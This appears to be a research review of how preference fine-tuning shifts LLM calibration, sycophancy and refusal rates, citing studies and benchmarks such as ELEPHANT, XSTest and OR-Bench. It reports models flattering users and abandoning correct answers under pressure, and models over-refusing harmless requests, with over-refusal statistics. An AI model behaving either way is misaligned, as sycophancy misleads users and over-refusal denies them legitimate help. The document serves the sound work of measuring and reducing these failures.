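Reinforcement learning without preference data can also make calibration worse. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) finds this with GRPO-style training and attributes it to updates that depend only on reward. Its tests were mainly on math.

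Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue in a September 2026 position paper, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, that the problem persists because training improves what developers measure, and they generally don't measure calibration. They reviewed public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them. This lack of measurement could explain why nobody corrects the damage, but it can't fully explain how the damage arises, because OpenAI did measure GPT-4's calibration and post-training still made it worse. Measurement helps only if developers use the result to choose a checkpoint or change the training.

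*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026), the most carefully controlled recent test, found no clear effect on calibration. Sahoo used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to agree with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for words such as "definitely". On 1,000 MMLU questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.097 to 0.103. Sahoo then pooled the two models' results and repeatedly split them at random into two groups. A difference at least that large appeared in 38% of the splits, so the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

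That doesn't show that the training left calibration unchanged. The 95% confidence interval for each model's ECE was about 0.05 wide. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the true change could be anywhere from about −0.03 to +0.04. The result is evidence against damage as large as the average rise of 0.16 that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, at least in this run, but it can't distinguish a small harm from none. Sahoo estimates that reliably detecting a change of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions, stronger training, or both.

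The study also provides little evidence about ordinary preference fine-tuning. It used a deliberately artificial reward instead of preference pairs, and the training may have been too weak to change the model much. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts. The paper attributes this to instruction tuning, but also describes the starting model as merely pretrained. If the starting model had already been through preference training, some loss of calibration could have happened before the first measurement.

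### Recalibrating after training

The simplest repair is temperature scaling. Developers choose a number τ (the temperature), raise the probability of each answer option to the power 1/τ, and rescale the results to add up to one. A τ above 1 makes the model less confident. On a question with two options, for example, a τ of 2.3 lowers a probability of 0.95 to about 0.78. Developers pick the τ that best fits a set of questions with known answers. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

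A temperature that works on one kind of question can fail on another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models that had been through RLHF or DPO. When they fitted the temperature on multiple-choice questions like those in the test, expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.02 and 0.06. When they fitted it on general instructions instead, ECE fell for two models and rose for the other two, including from 0.178 to 0.251 in a Tülu model based on Llama 3.1. Developers should check a fitted temperature on questions from a different source before relying on it.

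More flexible corrections have the same limitation and need more data. Sahoo fitted 20 parameters to 200 MMLU questions and tested the correction on 800 others from the same five subjects, where it reduced ECE by 40% to 64%. After correction, the model trained to agree had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.037 for a control model trained on correct answers. Sahoo interprets the gap as lasting damage from the reward, but this is doubtful because the starting model's ECE after the same kind of correction was 0.060, worse than either. Also, with 800 questions in 11 bins, chance gaps between accuracy and confidence in each bin would typically give even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.04.

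Developers can also repair calibration with further training. Xie and colleagues found that SFT on the seven tasks cut their model's ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. For math and trivia questions, the training examples were correct answers sampled from the model itself, which helped preserve its skills.

The repair made the model's confidence usable. In one application, software looked up extra documents whenever confidence fell below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 barely changed how often it did so (from 25% to 31% of questions), because nearly all the confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change raised the rate from 2% to 84%. But the SFT data covered the same tasks as the tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to other tasks.

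Jin and colleagues tried to extend the improvement to questions unlike the training data by training models to spread their probability more evenly while still answering correctly. On such questions, Mistral-7B's ECE fell from 0.335 to 0.082, but its accuracy also fell, from 59.8% to 51.6%. Llama lost less accuracy, 2.4 points, while its ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.105.

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the pretrained model to correct the fine-tuned model's confidence without changing the fine-tuned model's parameters. It warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong. Such corrections change the model's numerical confidence but not the wording of its answers, so to a user who sees only the text, the answers will sound as confident as before.

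### Scoring "I don't know"

Whether a model will admit that it doesn't know matters to people who read only its text. Most benchmarks discourage this admission because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense take up an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that such scoring leads developers to train models that guess. Preference labels could have the same effect if labellers prefer a confident answer they can't check to an admission of ignorance.

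Taking points away for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − c × (1 − p) on average. Guessing pays only when

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and to 90% with a penalty of 9. The prompt should state the penalty, since the model can't otherwise determine the threshold.

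AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one. Its main score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. The firm also reports accuracy and a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, model A gets 50 right and 40 wrong and declines 10, while model B gets 45 right and 15 wrong and declines 40. Model A has the higher accuracy, but its hallucination rate is 80% (40 of 50) and its main score is 10. Model B has a hallucination rate of 27% (15 of 55) and a main score of 30.

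A model can give far fewer wrong answers while its accuracy barely changes, as two versions of Google's Gemini show. Artificial Analysis measured an accuracy of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points between the two, which is about 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.

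A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate alone doesn't make a model useful. In Artificial Analysis's standings from early autumn 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and a main score of 43. Those two figures imply about 24 wrong answers and 9 abstentions per 100 questions, so it guessed wrongly instead of abstaining on roughly 73% of the questions it didn't get right.

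These figures compare finished models, so none isolates the effect of preference fine-tuning. To measure that effect, a developer has to ask the SFT checkpoint and the preference-tuned model the same questions, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each. Safety refusals need to be counted separately, because they don't express ignorance.

The developer should also compare the results from before and after fine-tuning question by question. Suppose abstentions rise from 10 to 30 per 100 questions. The hallucination rate would fall whether the 20 new abstentions replaced wrong answers or right ones. In the first case the model has become better at admitting ignorance, but in the second it now declines questions it used to answer correctly.

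## Sycophancy

A sycophantic language model tells users what they want to hear, even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. The word covers at least three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, a model drops a correct answer or accepts a false claim because the user disagrees. In sycophantic praise, it compliments users or their work more than they deserve. It can also endorse a user's conduct, for instance by telling someone who treated a friend badly that they did nothing wrong.

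A training run can change one form of sycophancy without changing the others, so each needs its own test. Earlier research cited in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that agreement and flattery correspond to independent directions in a model's activations.

### A test for each behaviour

Agreement is the easiest form of sycophancy to measure because developers can use questions with known answers. They ask a question, object to the model's correct answer without giving evidence, and check whether the model changes it. In a related test of opinions by Perez and colleagues, the user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions. A model that always sides with the user scores 100%, and one that ignores the user's views should score about 50%.

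To test for flattery, developers need work of known quality, such as essays or proofs with planted mistakes. The model gives feedback on the work, and an LLM judge rates how flattering the feedback is. Bhalla and colleagues rated praise of the user on a scale from 1 to 7. The judge's instructions need to distinguish flattery from a kind tone. *FIGS* (2026) instructs the judge to ignore warmth and empathy and look for sentences that give the user more credit than the conversation supports. Developers can also avoid rating quality by presenting the same idea twice, once as the user's and once as another person's, and comparing the model's verdicts. Syco-Bench, a set of tests used in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), measures this kind of favouritism.

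Tests of sycophancy about a user's conduct often use posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in the ELEPHANT benchmark. It has 2,000 posts whose writers the readers blamed, and a model counts as sycophantic if it says the writer was not at fault. Because readers can be wrong, ELEPHANT also has 1,591 pairs of posts that tell the same story from each side. A model that tells both writers they were not at fault is probably siding with whoever wrote the post.

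Wording also matters in these tests. *SyPS* (2026) includes a useful control in which the model judges the same statement after a neutral request and after a user asks for reassurance. The difference between the two answers shows how much the user's wish for approval affects the model's answer.

### The two-turn test in detail

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers*, by a team led from Stanford University, is the most thorough before-and-after study of sycophantic agreement. The team put all 14,042 test questions from MMLU to 49 models and checkpoints, and kept 1,000 of the 1,032 questions that all 49 answered correctly. Using the same questions for every model matters because if each checkpoint faced objections only on its own correct answers, a more accurate checkpoint would also face them on harder questions.

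After the model answered, the user objected in one of 11 ways. Some objections were mild, such as "Are you sure?" and "Someone thinks that answer is wrong." In others, the user cited an expert, a textbook or majority opinion, and in the most forceful, the user ordered the model to correct itself immediately. None contained an argument or named another answer. The model then had to reply with a single letter. The sycophantic agreement rate was the share of replies that changed from right to wrong, averaged over the 11 objections.

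For OLMo 3 7B, the rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Individual objections had very different effects. One made the SFT checkpoint abandon 65.4% of its answers, which accounts for almost half of the average, and another never made it abandon any. After DPO, the rate had risen for ten of the 11 objections and was still zero for the other. The direction of the change therefore doesn't depend on a single phrase, but a different set of objections could easily have given rates of 7% and 26%. (Those are the averages without the most effective objection.)

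Several other choices affect the result:

- **Naming an answer.** Objections such as "But isn't the answer C?" are much more effective. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that naming an answer made models adopt the user's answer more often, by 14 to 49 percentage points depending on the model and type of question.
- **The position of formatting instructions.** Automatic scoring usually requires an instruction such as "answer with the letter only". When Gupta and colleagues moved it from the objection to the original question, one model gave way 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often on the same questions. The wording of the instruction also changed slightly.
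- **Sampling.** The Stanford team recorded only the model's most probable reply. Suppose a model has two possible replies, and its probability of giving way rises from 5% to 45% on every question. The measured rate would stay at zero. A further rise to 55% would take it to 100%. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by sampling 20 replies to each question.

The questions in the Stanford test were also easy, since even the weakest models answered them correctly. A model may give way more often when it is less sure of its answer. "Correct yourself" is an instruction as well as an objection, so a model that changes its answer may just be following the instruction. Asking again without objecting would show how many answers change anyway.

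### Why OLMo 3 became more sycophantic

About half of OLMo 3's preference pairs were the single-pair data from section 1, with chosen answers from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. In most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from a pool of 23 models. When the Stanford team trained the SFT checkpoint on each dataset separately, the sycophantic agreement rate reached 38.1% with the single-pair data and 21.1% with the GPT-judged data.

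The team's explanation starts from DPO's implicit reward. When one "teacher" model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of how much likelier the first teacher is than the second to write a given answer. A habit that the chosen teacher shows 20 times as often will earn a large reward, even if both teachers show it rarely. This suggests a simple predictor of how sycophantic the trained "student" will be:

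log (chosen teacher's sycophantic agreement rate / rejected teacher's rate)

For OLMo 3's teachers, the rates were 13.6% and 0.6%, so the predictor was about 3.1. The team trained 15 more students with different pairs of teachers from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. The predictor accounted for 76% of the variance in the students' rates.

The teachers' absolute rates mattered less. Qwen3-4B gave way on only 6.7% of questions, but a student trained to prefer its answers to Qwen3-0.6B's gave way on 28.0%. OLMo 2 32B gave way on 27.1%, but a student trained to prefer its answers to those of OLMo 2 7B, which gave way on 46.4%, ended at 11.9%. Reversing the labels on OLMo 3's original single-pair data, so that Qwen3-0.6B's answers were preferred, lowered the rate to 0.6%.

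Larger teachers were usually more sycophantic, so it is hard to tell whether the student learns from the difference in sycophancy or from some other difference between strong and weak models. In the OLMo 2 family, the smaller model was more sycophantic, and preferring its answers gave a higher student rate (17.9%) than preferring the larger model's (11.9%), which supports the team's explanation. But Qwen3-14B, at 5.3%, was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, and preferring its answers still raised the student's rate to 24.5%, although the predictor had implied a small fall. Sycophancy measured on one test may be a rough proxy for a broader difference between the teachers.

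DPO isn't the only method with this problem. Six other objectives that learn from a contrast between good and bad answers (KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO) all gave rates at least as high as DPO's. Ordinary SFT on the chosen answers gave 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from pushing the model away from the rejected answers.

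The preference data contains no obvious examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of it is conversations with more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs. The model never gives up a correct answer in those 11. The chosen answers aren't more agreeable in general either. When exactly one of the two answers endorses a user's false premise, that answer is the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

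Filtering did not reduce sycophancy, though it removed the 60,000 pairs whose effect on the model's activations best matched the change between the SFT and DPO checkpoints. Training on a random 10,000 of the single-pair examples raised the sycophancy rate only to 14.3%, while training on 75,000 raised it to 31.1%, about as high as in the released DPO checkpoint. The effect seems to come from a slight tendency spread over many pairs, so reading the data for sycophantic examples would not have revealed it.

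### Tülu 3 and the choice of teachers

DPO had the opposite effect on Tülu 3 8B, lowering its sycophantic agreement rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. The rate fell further to 5.3% after the final stage. Tülu 3's developers had also used a GPT judge to choose among answers from many models rather than a fixed pair of teachers.

To test whether the model or the data made the difference, the Stanford team retrained Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint on OLMo 3's preference data, and the sycophancy rate rose to 28.6%. They then kept Tülu 3's prompts but regenerated the answers with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, which gave a rate of 27.0%. The same starting model can therefore become more or less sycophantic depending on which models wrote the answers, even with the same prompts.

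The team recommends choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, or having a judge select from a large pool of models. But a judge doesn't guarantee a good result, since OLMo 3's GPT-judged data still raised the sycophancy rate from 12.5% to 21.1%. Testing the teachers for sycophancy first takes little compute compared with a training run. All the students had seven or eight billion parameters, so the results may differ for larger models.

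### Test, model or context?

In Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, Bhalla and colleagues trained the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on OLMo 3's SFT data and then its preference data, using DPO for the second stage. They measured sycophancy with a suite that combined three published tests. The SFT checkpoint already scored high, and DPO barely changed the overall score, which surprised the researchers because they had expected an increase.

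The one exception was pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics, which the SFT checkpoint answered neutrally and factually, while the DPO model praised the user. The researchers found this by searching the preference data for unusual patterns. They then tried to prevent the model from learning to give this praise, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant.

The choice of model probably doesn't explain why Goodfire and the Stanford team got different results. Tülu 3 is also built on Llama 3.1 8B, and training it on OLMo 3's preference data made it much more sycophantic in the Stanford test. The two SFT checkpoints were trained on different data, though, so the comparison isn't exact.

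Stronger evidence comes from running different tests on the same checkpoints. Yang and colleagues tested the public OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints with ELEPHANT, Perez's opinion questions, and escalating objections to answers about math and medicine. The table shows their results alongside the Stanford team's.

| Test | OLMo 3 7B, SFT → DPO | Tülu 3 8B, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Objection names no answer (Stanford team) | 12.5% → 31.6% | 11.4% → 7.0% |
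| Objection names a wrong answer (Stanford team) | 97.5% → 96.7% | 71.4% → 61.2% |
| Escalating objections (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agreement with the user's opinions (Yang and colleagues) | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| ELEPHANT (Yang and colleagues) | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

DPO raised OLMo 3's score by 19 points on one test and by no more than four on any other. The checkpoints are the same, so the difference must come from the tests. Part of the reason is that a rate of 97.5% has almost no room to rise. That can't be the whole reason, because the Tülu 3 model retrained on OLMo 3's data gave way more often on a test where the objection named no answer (from 11.4% to 28.6%) but less often on one where the objection named a wrong answer (from 71.4% to 60.8%). Averaging those two tests would have hidden most of the change.

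The physics result shows that sycophancy also depends on context. A model can become more flattering on one narrow subject without any change in its score on a general suite, because the suite has few or no prompts on that subject.

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. Across three models and three tests, it raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. SFT checkpoints already had at least 92% of the preference-tuned model's score. On the opinion test, that percentage understates the effect of preference training, because a neutral model would score about 50%. Tülu 3 went from 34.8 points above that baseline to 42.0, so its SFT checkpoint had 83% of the preference-tuned model's excess. Yang and colleagues also point out that much of the SFT data came from models that had already undergone preference training.

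Their results are still compatible with the Stanford team's. Most of a model's sycophancy can come from pretraining and SFT, while the preference data determines whether the last part of training increases or reduces it.

### Where the reward for agreement comes from

Section 1 described the proof by Shapira and colleagues that agreement spreads when agreeing answers tend to earn more reward. They trace the extra reward to the labellers. The relevant measure is the log-odds that labellers prefer an answer that agrees with the user's false belief to one that corrects it, averaged over all such pairs of answers. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the labellers' choices exactly, the reward model will score agreeing answers higher on average if and only if this average is positive.

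A reward model can favour correction even when labellers choose agreement most of the time, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose labellers prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. They choose agreement about 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, so the reward model will score correction slightly higher on average.

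Labellers might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest that shared mistakes should be a worse problem when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but they haven't tested this.

They also derive the smallest correction that would stop agreement from increasing. Developers would subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief:

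penalty = β × log (average of exp(reward/β) for agreeing answers / the same average for correcting answers)

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. If agreeing answers all score 0.1 higher than correcting ones, the penalty is 0.1. The model trained with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF model, among all models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training.

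Real preference data only partly supports this account. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human judgements. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. On false moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the bias depends heavily on who labels the data and what they are asked to judge.

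An explanation based on labellers doesn't fit OLMo 3's data, because the chosen answers rarely endorsed false premises. The reward for giving way seems to have come instead from the difference between the teachers. Shapira and colleagues' theorem applies whatever the source of the reward, but it doesn't explain how preferences learned from ordinary single-turn prompts extend to a user's objection in the second turn.

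Rewards based on well-meaning values can also encourage agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write two sets of grading instructions for each of 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. One set favoured the value and the other favoured its opposite. The prompt to Claude didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions favouring social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B on each set with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using an LLM judge to apply the instructions.

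The trained models answered thousands of prompts in which users made doubtful claims. Those trained to favour the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with neutral instructions. For all 20 values, training a model to favour the value led to more inappropriate agreement than training it to favour the opposite. The gap was largest for supportiveness (6.0 points), followed by narrative integrity (4.7) and social harmony (4.0). The average gap was 0.3 points after ten training steps and 1.7 after 500, and it was still growing when training stopped.

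The researchers picked these values because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. When they picked 20 values at random, the effect went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a reward for kindness can produce sycophancy, but not how often it does so in practice.

### User memory and long conversations

Most sycophancy tests start with an empty conversation, whereas many chatbots add stored information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the test prompt. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7.0 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the added text alone doesn't explain the increase.

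Long context alone didn't increase agreement in this test. Adding about 32,000 tokens of unrelated science, math and coding questions lowered the agreement rate by 1.5 points. When the same material came between the profile and the test prompt, the total increase in agreement fell from 7.0 points to 2.4. Conversations that revealed someone's personality raised agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when that person wasn't the user in the test.

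For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people, with an average of 90 queries each. They asked five models for advice on personal conflicts and had an LLM judge check whether the advice recognised any wrongdoing by the user. Adding a memory profile increased sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. In Llama 4 Scout, the full conversation history had a significant effect but the profile didn't. Even invented conversations unrelated to the user raised that model's sycophancy by 15%.

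Neither study compared checkpoints from before and after preference training. Developers can make this comparison by running each test on both checkpoints, with and without a profile. Suppose training raises sycophancy from 20% to 22% without a profile and from 25% to 35% with one. Testing only without profiles would show the two-point rise but miss the ten-point rise for users with stored profiles.

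### Needless disagreement

A model can avoid sycophancy by never changing its answers when users disagree. It would keep all its correct answers in the two-turn test, but it would also keep its wrong ones. Developers therefore need to test whether the model accepts corrections when the user is right.

Developers can extend the two-turn test to valid corrections by taking questions that the model answered wrongly, having the user suggest the correct answer, and counting how often the model adopts it. Gupta and colleagues recommend reporting these changes separately from changes from right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a model gives way to 30% of wrong objections and accepts 80% of right ones before training, then 5% and 20% afterwards. Its sycophantic agreement rate has fallen by 25 points, but it now rejects most valid corrections. The gap between the two percentages has shrunk from 50 points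 to 15, so the model has become worse at telling good objections from bad ones.

A high acceptance rate isn't enough, because a model that adopts every suggestion would score 100%. The questions a model gets wrong also tend to be harder than those it gets right. The evaluation should therefore use the same two sets of questions for both checkpoints, one that both answer correctly and one that both answer wrongly.

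A very low sycophancy score needs further checking, as the OLMo 3 student trained on reversed labels shows. Its sycophancy rate of 0.6% was among the best in the study, but its accuracy on MMLU was 39.3%, compared with 56.3% for the SFT checkpoint. Some of that loss came from long answers that reached the test's length limit before giving a letter. Among answers with a readable letter, the student was right about 50% of the time, compared with about 57% for the SFT checkpoint. The Stanford team didn't report whether the student would accept a valid correction.

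Tests of claims and opinions have the same gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define strong opposition to a valid claim as inappropriate pushback, but leave it out of their main score. Their test prompts also have no category for claims that are simply true, so they would be poorly suited to finding such pushback.

To test praise, developers can mix excellent work with flawed work and check whether the model invents faults in the excellent pieces. To test judgments of conduct, they can include posts whose writers the forum's readers supported. They can also use the two-sided stories in ELEPHANT, since a model that blames both writers is probably disagreeing with whoever is speaking. For open-ended advice, ELEPHANT scores human replies the same way as the model's, so developers can use the human score as a reference point instead of zero. A model that comforts people far less often than human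 advisers do may have been overcorrected.

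## Shifts in what the model refuses

When a request sounds dangerous, a model can fail by helping with something harmful or by refusing something harmless, such as a question about killing weeds. Preference fine-tuning can simultaneously change the harmful compliance rate (the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils) and the over-refusal rate (the share of harmless requests that it refuses).

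Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that sound alarming:

| | Before the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 180 (90%) | 190 (95%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 40 (20%) | 80 (40%) |

A test with only harmful requests would show the refusal rate rising from 90% to 95%, but not over-refusal doubling from 20% to 40%. The trade would probably look worse in real use, where most people who ask alarming-sounding questions have ordinary reasons. If 1% of such requests were harmful, the new model would refuse 5 more harmful requests and 1,980 more harmless ones out of every 10,000. A developer might accept that if the harmful answers were dangerous enough, but would need both refusal rates to decide.

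A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful prompts, and training can produce such a model quickly. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, fine-tuned five models on refusals alone. Within ten training steps, Llama 3 8B went from refusing 80% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones to refusing nearly all of both.

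### What the benchmarks contain

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions, written by hand, and 200 unsafe ones. The harmless questions cover ten types, with 25 of each. Some use a word with two meanings, and others ask about video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The unsafe questions are small edits of the harmless ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) becomes one about killing a person, and a model that reacts to the word "kill" will treat both alike.

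By 2024, XSTest's harmless questions had become too easy, and Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of them properly. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) therefore generated a much larger set for *OR-Bench*. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote toxic prompts and rewrote each one into five that sounded harmful but weren't. Three other models then voted on which rewrites were harmless. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories, and the benchmark adds 600 toxic ones to catch models that answer everything. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewrites were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those kept would still be harmful.

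OR-Bench has a hard subset of about 1,000 harmless prompts, chosen because several leading models of the time refused them. The subset is useful for comparing checkpoints, because random everyday prompts produce very few refusals. However, a 40% refusal rate on the subset doesn't mean that a model refuses 40% of its users' harmless requests.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains only harmful requests. The researchers found that earlier collections had over three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm, so they included ten for each of 44 topics, 440 in all. They also reworded every request in 20 ways, including slang, ciphers and other languages (the next section covers unusual request formats).

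Developers should check that none of these prompts are in the training data. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, 196 of 1,000 test prompts from BeaverTails, another collection of harmful requests, overlapped with the safety material used in pretraining. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used all 250 of XSTest's harmless questions to train models to separate toxic prompts from ones that only sound toxic.

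### Why the two rates tend to move together

Models that refuse harmful requests more often usually refuse harmless ones more often too. Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89.

Lu and colleagues observed the same link within single training runs. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of toxic prompts. The two larger models ended up refusing more than 90% of toxic prompts, but also more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded toxic. Lu and colleagues attribute the refusals of harmless prompts to similar gradients, which are the directions in which training on each prompt would move the model's parameters. Training on one prompt changes the model's answer to another roughly in proportion to how similar their gradients are. Toxic prompts and harmless ones that sounded toxic had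 similar gradients throughout training, so learning to refuse the toxic prompts also taught the model to refuse the harmless ones.

Their experiment used SFT, but the same similarity could make both rates fall together when preference fine-tuning makes refusals less likely. More refusals of harmless requests don't always come with a gain in safety, however. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 141 biology prompts, running each prompt five times. Between versions 4.6 and 4.7, refusals of benign research prompts rose from 32.9% to 76.6%. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt (one with both legitimate and harmful uses), so a test using only those prompts would have shown no change. Because the comparison is between finished models, it doesn't show which training stage caused the change.

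### Refusals lost during DPO

DPO can remove refusals even when its data isn't about safety. *Similar Models Learn Differently* applied DPO to the two versions of a small OLMo 2 model from section 1, whose pretraining ended on either web pages or safety material. The two DPO datasets were about 20,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers, and UltraFeedback, which had 60,000 pairs scored by a language model. The table shows how many percentage points each version's refusal rate fell between SFT and DPO, averaged over three runs.

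| Preference data | End of pretraining | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest, unsafe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Web pages | 1.6 | 10.2 | 15.5 |
| Chatbot Arena | Safety material | 1.0 | 7.7 | 11.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Web pages | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Safety material | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 |

Whether a developer notices the loss of refusals depends on the test. After training on Chatbot Arena votes, the web version refused only about eight fewer of AdvBench's 520 requests, but its refusal rate on XSTest's unsafe questions fell by 15.5 points. The study doesn't establish why, but AdvBench consists of direct commands, which may be easier to recognise as harmful than XSTest's short questions. AdvBench can also be so easy that good and mediocre models score alike. A version with far more pretraining still refused 99.7% of AdvBench after DPO on UltraFeedback,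 but only 84.7% of XSTest's unsafe questions and 70.9% of BeaverTails.

Training on UltraFeedback did more damage than training on Chatbot Arena, but it also took about three times as many steps, so the comparison doesn't show which data is worse. Training without preference data can also reduce refusals. Using GRPO to train the web version to find greatest common divisors lowered its refusal rate by an average of 16.9 points across the three tests.

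The over-refusal results make the safety version look less impressive. In the UltraFeedback runs, its refusal rate fell 11.3 points less than the web version's on OR-Bench's toxic prompts, but also 13.5 points less on the hard harmless ones. It had kept a general tendency to refuse, and some of the refusals the web version lost were probably ones a developer would be glad to lose. Keeping more refusals of harmful requests doesn't always mean more over-refusal. In a repeat of the experiment with Pythia, another small model, the safety version again kept more of its harmful-request refusals, yet both versions ended with an over-refusal rate of about 38%.

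All of these models had about a billion parameters, and the main OLMo versions scored no better than chance on MMLU, so the losses may differ in size in stronger models. Results from a larger model support the warning about benchmarks. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach Llama 3.1 8B grade-school math. The fine-tuned model gave fewer harmful answers than the original on SORRY-Bench but more on a set of clearly harmful prompts from BeaverTails.

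### Opposite shifts from the same preference data

Zbib and colleagues measured both rates on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts. They fine-tuned each model on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals, then applied DPO with 20,000 pairs. In half of the pairs, the chosen answer refused a harmful request and the rejected one complied, while in the other half, the chosen answer helped with a harmless request and the rejected one refused.

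| Model | Harmless prompts refused, SFT → DPO | Harmful prompts refused, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6% → 13.7% | 92.4% → 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.6% → 17.9% | 92.8% → 86.1% |
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5% → 16.3% | 92.3% → 88.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% → 31.3% | 92.8% → 96.2% |

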